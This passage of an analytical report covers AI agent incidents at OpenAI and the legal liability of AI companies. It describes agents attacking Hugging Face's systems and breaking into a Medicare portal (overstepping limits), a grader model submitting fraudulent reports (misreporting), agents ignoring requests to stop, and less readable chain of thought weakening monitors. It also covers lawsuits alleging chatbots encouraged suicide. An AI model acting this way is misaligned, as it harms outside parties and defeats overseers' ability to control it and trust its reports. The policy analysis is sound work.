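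The agents were pursuing high scores on a test, and none of this shows that they wanted to harm anyone or to survive. They were also often bad at working together. Some ignored requests to stop interfering with the others' work. Others refused to take part, and one wrote that the group's behaviour was "clearly unethical". Hugging Face, with the help of its own AI tools, stopped the attack within days. To cause human extinction, agents would have to keep control of computers, money and equipment while people tried to stop them, and these agents did not come close to doing that.

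Still, a finding of negligence doesn't make the warning less serious. If one of the best-funded AI companies could overlook a swarm of its own agents for a week, smaller companies will probably make similar mistakes with equally capable models. Someone may also remove the safeguards on purpose. The hundredfold improvement OpenAI measured is only partly reassuring. If the usual protections cut the rate of attacks on outside systems from one test run in 100 to one in 10,000, a million runs would still produce about 100 attacks.

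Evidence that agents behave this way even with good safeguards would considerably strengthen the case for early warning. The most recent of OpenAI's 19 cases is slight evidence of this. On 6 October, after OpenAI had announced much stricter monitoring, a model it used as an automatic grader tried to submit fraudulent reports about what it had found. But OpenAI found and disclosed the case within ten days, which suggests that detection had improved.

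### Remedies that both readings support

Compulsory incident reporting is the easiest remedy for the two sides to agree on, because safety regulators need to know when ordinary products fail, and people who fear catastrophe need to know about the small failures that might precede it. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, and Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that America's existing transparency laws would not cover these events.

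The details of reporting rules matter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine examples from safety-critical industries. It identifies choices for lawmakers, including whether to make reporting compulsory, whether to let those who report stay anonymous, and whether to count near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. A rule that covered near misses might have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in late May. A deadline and a named government contact would have helped more with the Medicare breach, because OpenAI waited four weeks after recording it and then reported it to a public inbox.

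Investigators also need evidence, so *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep information such as an agent's chain of thought and tool use, and share it on request. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research about 1,300 agent transcripts, which METR called an excellent precedent. But OpenAI asked them to examine only one week in July, and its own report left out the instructions it had given the agents.

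Limits on deployment would not have covered the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had not released and never planned to. Useful limits have to cover what companies run internally. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and testing. After a severe alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Both sides could support making such precautions compulsory.

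They disagree more about whether the tests should happen at all. One of Newport's readers objected to his proposal, arguing that criminals and hostile states will build such agents anyway, so the companies have to learn what their models can do under the same conditions. That is a good argument for testing, but it doesn't justify resuming a test before finding out why the agents could reach the internet.

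Slower development appeals mainly to people who see the incidents as a warning, but OpenAI has already slowed down a little. It paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. "I think it is a good time to slow down," Altman said, as Mowshowitz reported. Such a pause also makes sense to someone who thinks AI is a normal product, since a carmaker may stop a production line to repair a fault.

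The two sides disagree about when OpenAI should resume. If the incidents were ordinary product failures, it can resume once it has repaired the test environment and shown that the monitors work. If they were early signs of something worse, it also needs evidence that the same controls will work on a more capable model, which might be better at evading them. When OpenAI described problems with another unreleased model, Dean Ball, who works there, called for "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency". In reply, Mowshowitz agreed that alarmism wasn't the solution but wrote that "the correct amount of alarm is not zero". Ball and Mowshowitz could agree on most of the engineering and still disagree about how much proof to require before the next training run.

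### Why case reports can't give a rate

A list of incidents shows what can happen, but not how often. If OpenAI's 19 cases came from two billion runs, the rate would be about one in 100 million. That low rate could understate the problem, because a single case can involve hundreds of agents, as the Hugging Face attack did, and OpenAI may have missed many other cases. A useful rate would also separate short runs from long runs on very hard tasks, where OpenAI found the worst behaviour.

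Trends are just as hard to establish. The concentration of cases in May and June might mean that agents behaved worst then, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly after the attack. A future decline could be misleading too. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than earlier models' did. If monitors depend on that text, published incidents could fall while actual incidents rise.

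Companies also choose what to disclose. On 4 September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki for software developers. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI has been much more open since, but outsiders cannot tell what remains unpublished.

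Selection also distorts comparisons between companies. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Anthropic's agents may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have described more of what it found. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. Penalising companies by the number of incidents they publish would discourage the openness that both sides want.

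Outside examiners could produce better figures by randomly sampling each company's agent runs, including internal tests, every few months and applying the same definition of a serious incident to all of them. Because serious incidents are rare, the examiners would also need to check extra runs of the riskiest kinds, such as long tasks with internet access, and report those separately. To learn how many incidents their monitors miss, they could plant known examples of misbehaviour in the sample and count how many the monitors catch.

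## Courts and regulators that treat AI as a product

If AI is a normal product, its maker should say what it is for, test it for that use and pay when a defect hurts someone. Courts have begun to apply the last rule. An American judge has allowed claims that a chatbot app was defectively designed to proceed, and a German court has held Google responsible for what its AI wrote about a publisher. Neither decision is a final judgment on who must pay for an injury. Product law also works best for harms that a company can afford to compensate.

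### What an injured person has to prove

Product liability law makes manufacturers pay when a defect in their goods injures someone. People who sue over AI usually allege either a defective design or a failure to warn. Under a common test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger without costing too much or making the product much less useful. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that users wouldn't expect. The injured person must also show that the defect caused the harm, which usually means it was at least a substantial factor.

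Whether software counts as a product or a service matters because of strict liability. In most American states, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, while someone harmed by a service normally has to prove carelessness. Suppose a company consults psychologists, tests a chatbot for months and still releases a version that encourages a suicidal teenager. A jury might decide that the company took reasonable care, which would usually defeat a claim over a service. In a product case, the jury would ask whether the design was defective. The difference is smaller in practice, because comparing a design with a safer alternative is a lot like asking whether the designer was careless.

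Causation may be the hardest part. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. Some of those people would die by suicide whatever the chatbot wrote, so a death after such a conversation doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to it. The transcripts are much better evidence, especially if they show a person's intentions changing during the conversation.

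### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to it within months and believed the characters were real. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. That October she sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models.

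In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants argued that the Character.AI app was a service and that the American constitution protected its output as speech. In an order filed on 21 May, a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted neither argument at that stage. Courts had previously refused to treat the ideas in video games and Dungeons & Dragons books as products. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when an injured person claimed that it had distracted a driver. The judge made a similar distinction, ruling that Character.AI is a product so far as Garcia's claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

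The judge listed the app's failure to check users' ages, its lack of a way to report problems, and its characters' human mannerisms among the alleged design defects. The mannerisms are hard to separate from expression because they are themselves text, such as an "Uhm" that suggests nervousness. A car's brakes are clearly not an idea, but a chatbot affects its users almost entirely through words. Later courts will have to decide whether a model's tendency to agree with a distressed person is a design choice or expression.

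On free speech, the judge wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", but she did not rule that such output can never be speech. She let most of the claims proceed, including those for negligence and failure to warn. At this early stage, she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the claims. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute. The companies also agreed to settle similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability.

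The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents the order as a change in how the law treats software. It may be one, but a single trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman suggests that early victories like this could give plaintiffs false hope, but he also raises the possibility that their lawyers could "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

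### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), makes seven claims, including strict liability for defective design and failure to warn. They allege that ChatGPT advised Adam on suicide and offered to help him write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI has disputed the claims in court, as BAM Law's *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death* notes.

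The most useful allegation for a design claim is that OpenAI blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology for conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). If this is true, it is good evidence that an alternative design was technically possible. The Raines would still have to show that it was better, because a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide might cut off people it could have persuaded to get help.

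In February 2026 a judge consolidated *Raine* with other suits in the Superior Court of California as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises eight of the twelve. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, so age checks and parental controls alone wouldn't answer the plaintiffs' complaints. According to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), there were about two dozen suits by July, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. The litigation could last years. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the families were still waiting in November to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

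Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. In April a federal judge refused to pause a suit over his death while a state court considers one over hers. Both suits claim strict liability and negligence, but the federal case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and the state case whether it contributed to her killing (Daily Journal, 2026).

Claims over violence against other people are probably harder to win. In Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman in the 2025 Florida State University shooting was planning, and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts has disclosed the danger directly, but a future gunman may ask questions that each look harmless, and the dispute is then over how much the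 company should have inferred.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those in a case Meta settled with states in August. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are better understood as a single legal theory brought before eight courts than as separate conclusions about ChatGPT.

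Newport draws the same comparison with social media. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for millions of dollars over harm from their platforms, and he thinks AI companies could face similar losses. He argues that both industries presented their products as too fundamental or inevitable to restrict. The cases are also legally similar, because the plaintiffs in the March trial attacked the platforms' design, claiming that the companies had deliberately addicted children, according to the Associated Press' pretrial report *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026). AI companies are more exposed in one respect, because a company's own model writes every reply in a chatbot, while other users write most of what a teenager reads on Instagram.

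### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A German court ruled on a Google search summary, a narrower decision than Newport described when he told PBS that the court had made the creators of language models responsible for their text. In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for a scam saw an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results. It began with "yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Google's system had mixed in information about unrelated companies.

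The publisher and a subsidiary complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form, and three weeks later it asked for more information. On 28 May the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. (News of the ruling spread in June, which is why some accounts date it to that month.)

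Under German law, a search engine that only links to other people's pages is protected from liability for them until someone reports an obvious violation. The court held that this protection didn't apply because the overview was Google's own content. Google's system had evaluated the sources and arranged them into a new answer, which included a connection that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users know to check AI summaries against the links. The court answered that being able to check a false statement doesn't excuse it, and that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to check every link.

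In the German case against Google, the publisher relied on a company's right to protect its reputation, not on product liability law, and won an injunction rather than damages. Google both built the model and ran the search engine, so the ruling doesn't settle who would be liable if a small firm built a service on another company's model. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the ruling is also provisional, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported that Google planned to appeal.

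Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on the view that companies are responsible for what their AI says. He cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm under different laws. The Hamm ruling can be appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. But four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a perfume company's trademark and competition claims over AI-generated content about imitation scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) treats the Munich and Berlin decisions as signs that the debate is still open.

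Liability for every false statement could make AI less useful. TCI Law points out that Google could avoid most claims by programming its AI never to write anything negative about a company, but then the AI couldn't tell someone that an email was probably a fraud. A prominent warning above each summary would limit the AI less. Google's current warning is in small grey text at the end.

### New liability rules in Europe and a bill in Congress

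The European Union largely settled that software is a product when it adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. The directive covers software, including AI, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the new rules apply to products that go on sale after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies them. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself to sue a company.

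The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that one is likely. These rules could matter a great deal in a case about a language model, because the test results, training data and internal reports belong to the defendant.

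However, only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. The Munich publisher could not have used the directive, because it is a company and its complaint was about its reputation. A job applicant rejected by biased software would also need a different law. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so European courts may face the same problem as the Florida judge when the harm comes from a chatbot's words.

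In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous products. Companies could not use their terms of service to make customers give up these rights. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. Durbin is retiring, so another Democrat would have to lead for the party if Hawley reintroduced the bill.

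A common objection is that strict liability would discourage useful AI. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, thinks courts see the people a system harms but not the larger number it helps. A company can normally raise the price of a useful product to cover the injuries it causes. McGinnis's objection is stronger for a free medical chatbot, because the company would pay for the chatbot's mistakes but earn little from the illnesses it caught early. This is a reason to limit strict liability for some uses, but a company that ignored a known danger could still be liable for negligence.

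### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has tried to test an AI product before relaxing control over it. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Doctors check the system less as the pilot goes on.

The table shows what each stage could reveal. The last column gives the highest error rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors. It assumes the doctors notice every mistake.

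| Patients | What a doctor does | Highest error rate compatible with no errors so far |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6%, after all 500 |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The first stage both measures and prevents harm, because a doctor can stop a bad prescription before the patient uses it. In the second, the doctor can only correct the mistake later. In the third, detecting a problem may take a while. If 1% of decisions were wrong and a doctor checked 20 a week, the doctor would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one error in any given week and an 87% chance over ten weeks.

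Five hundred patients are too few to reveal rare dangers. A system that makes a seriously harmful choice once in 10,000 cases would have only about a 5% chance of making one during the first two stages. A test that small may be acceptable for acne creams, which most patients can stop using, but it would be a poor basis for letting AI prescribe heart drugs or opioids. A doctor who has approved 80 good prescriptions in a row may also stop reading carefully. If the company replaces the underlying model after the 500th patient, the earlier results may not apply to the new one, so the count should probably start again.

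Even so, the pilot shows the normal-product approach working. The system has one stated use and a short list of permitted outputs, and oversight decreases as evidence accumulates. By contrast, Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports on a man who alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Nobody had approved ChatGPT for medical advice, or needed to, because it has no fixed purpose.

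Product law generally holds manufacturers responsible for uses they should foresee, not just the ones on the label, so a chair has to survive someone standing on it. A company whose own figures show a million users discussing suicide every week can hardly call that use unforeseeable. Regulators could require tests for the most common sensitive uses, such as health, money and self-harm, whatever the company says the model is for. But a list of common uses would not have included breaking into a Medicare portal, which an OpenAI agent did while researching medical spending.

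### Harms that no company could pay for

Liability is meant to make companies careful by making them pay for accidents. It works less well if an accident would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. If a precaution would eliminate the risk for $1 billion a year, society should want it, but the company would save money by going without it. Liability can't provide compensation for extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim.

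Compulsory insurance could help with large accidents that fall short of a catastrophe. An insurer has reason to inspect a company and charge more if it is careless, so risky behaviour costs the company money before anyone is hurt. A 1957 law requires American nuclear operators to carry insurance, though it also limits what they owe after an accident. AI is harder to insure because insurers have few past losses on which to base their prices. Anthropic has told investors that it doubts the whole industry could cover a catastrophe.

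The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed another remedy, in which courts would award extra damages when a small accident shows that a company had risked a much larger one. If 1,000 such accidents happened for every $10 trillion catastrophe, the extra damages would need to be $10 billion per accident. If only 100 did, they would need to be $100 billion, enough to bankrupt the company in the example at its first accident. Nobody knows the right ratio, so a court couldn't calculate the penalty with any confidence. The proposal is still useful because even a rough penalty would give companies more reason to prevent near misses.

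### Assessment before release

Newport wants the government to make its voluntary risk assessments of new models compulsory, so that someone could act before a model causes harm. He told PBS that a company can't sell a car without an official safety rating, and that the public would push back if it put something dodgy in dog food. American cars don't need such a rating. Manufacturers certify for themselves that they meet government safety standards, and regulators can test cars and order recalls later. Dog food doesn't generally need approval before sale either. Newport's proposal is closer to the rules for new drugs and airliners, so treating AI like an ordinary consumer product would require less than he wants.

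His proposal may still be right, because the case for requiring approval in advance is strongest where a recall would come too late, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. But an assessment before release would miss models that companies use only internally, such as the main one behind the attack on Hugging Face. Examiners would need access to those too, and the power to delay a model, because companies could otherwise ignore their reports.

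American companies have promised something weaker. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

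Auditors whom the companies choose and pay also have a reason to avoid harsh conclusions, a familiar problem in financial accounting. Rules that let a regulator assign the auditor, or require the company to publish the auditor's findings, would reduce this conflict of interest. Auditors' access to evidence is just as important. So is their freedom to publish it, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

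Audits and liability can reinforce each other. If an auditor reports that a safeguard doesn't work, anyone the product later injures would have strong evidence against the company, which gives the company a reason to fix the safeguard. It also gives the company a reason to hire a lax auditor, so voluntary audits need more protection from this pressure than compulsory ones do.

### A company's own warnings as evidence

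Newport suggests that publishing reports on how dangerous AI is "might be a decision that comes back to haunt" the companies in court. American courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's own statements against it, and Garcia's complaint did something similar by relying heavily on what people at Google and Character.AI had known. She alleged that Google had earlier refused to release a chatbot built by Character.AI's founders, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees had worried that people would "ascribe too much meaning" to such a program's text. To support this, the complaint quoted the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, which Google researchers had co-written.

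The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited these allegations that the companies knew of the risk when it ruled that they plausibly had a duty to reduce it. In her Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also cited podcast interviews with one of the founders, Noam Shazeer, as evidence.

The warning has to match the harm, however. The worry about chatbots that seem human was close to what Garcia says happened to her son. An executive's prediction that superintelligence could kill everyone would do little to prove that his company foresaw a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of models like Claude Mythos, and it released such a model 18 days later. That statement would be much more useful to a plaintiff. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would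 probably quote the statement, and Anthropic would have to show how it had improved its safeguards before the release.

Warnings can also help the defence. According to the Florida order, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the injured person already knew the risk or never read the warning. A company could argue that its customers had often heard about the dangers of AI, but that argument should fail if the warnings were vague. A parent who has read about human extinction still doesn't know that an app may tell her son it is a real person. A warning also usually doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the company could easily have made safer.

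The greater danger is that companies will respond to lawsuits by writing less down. To avoid discouraging repairs, American evidence law generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof that the product was defective. There is no such general protection for warnings written before an accident, and a broad one would let companies escape responsibility by admitting dangers early. Compulsory reporting is a better solution because a company that must disclose its test results can't gain by staying silent. The European directive provides a further incentive. It lets a company escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but that will be hard to argue if the company or a rival has already described the danger publicly.
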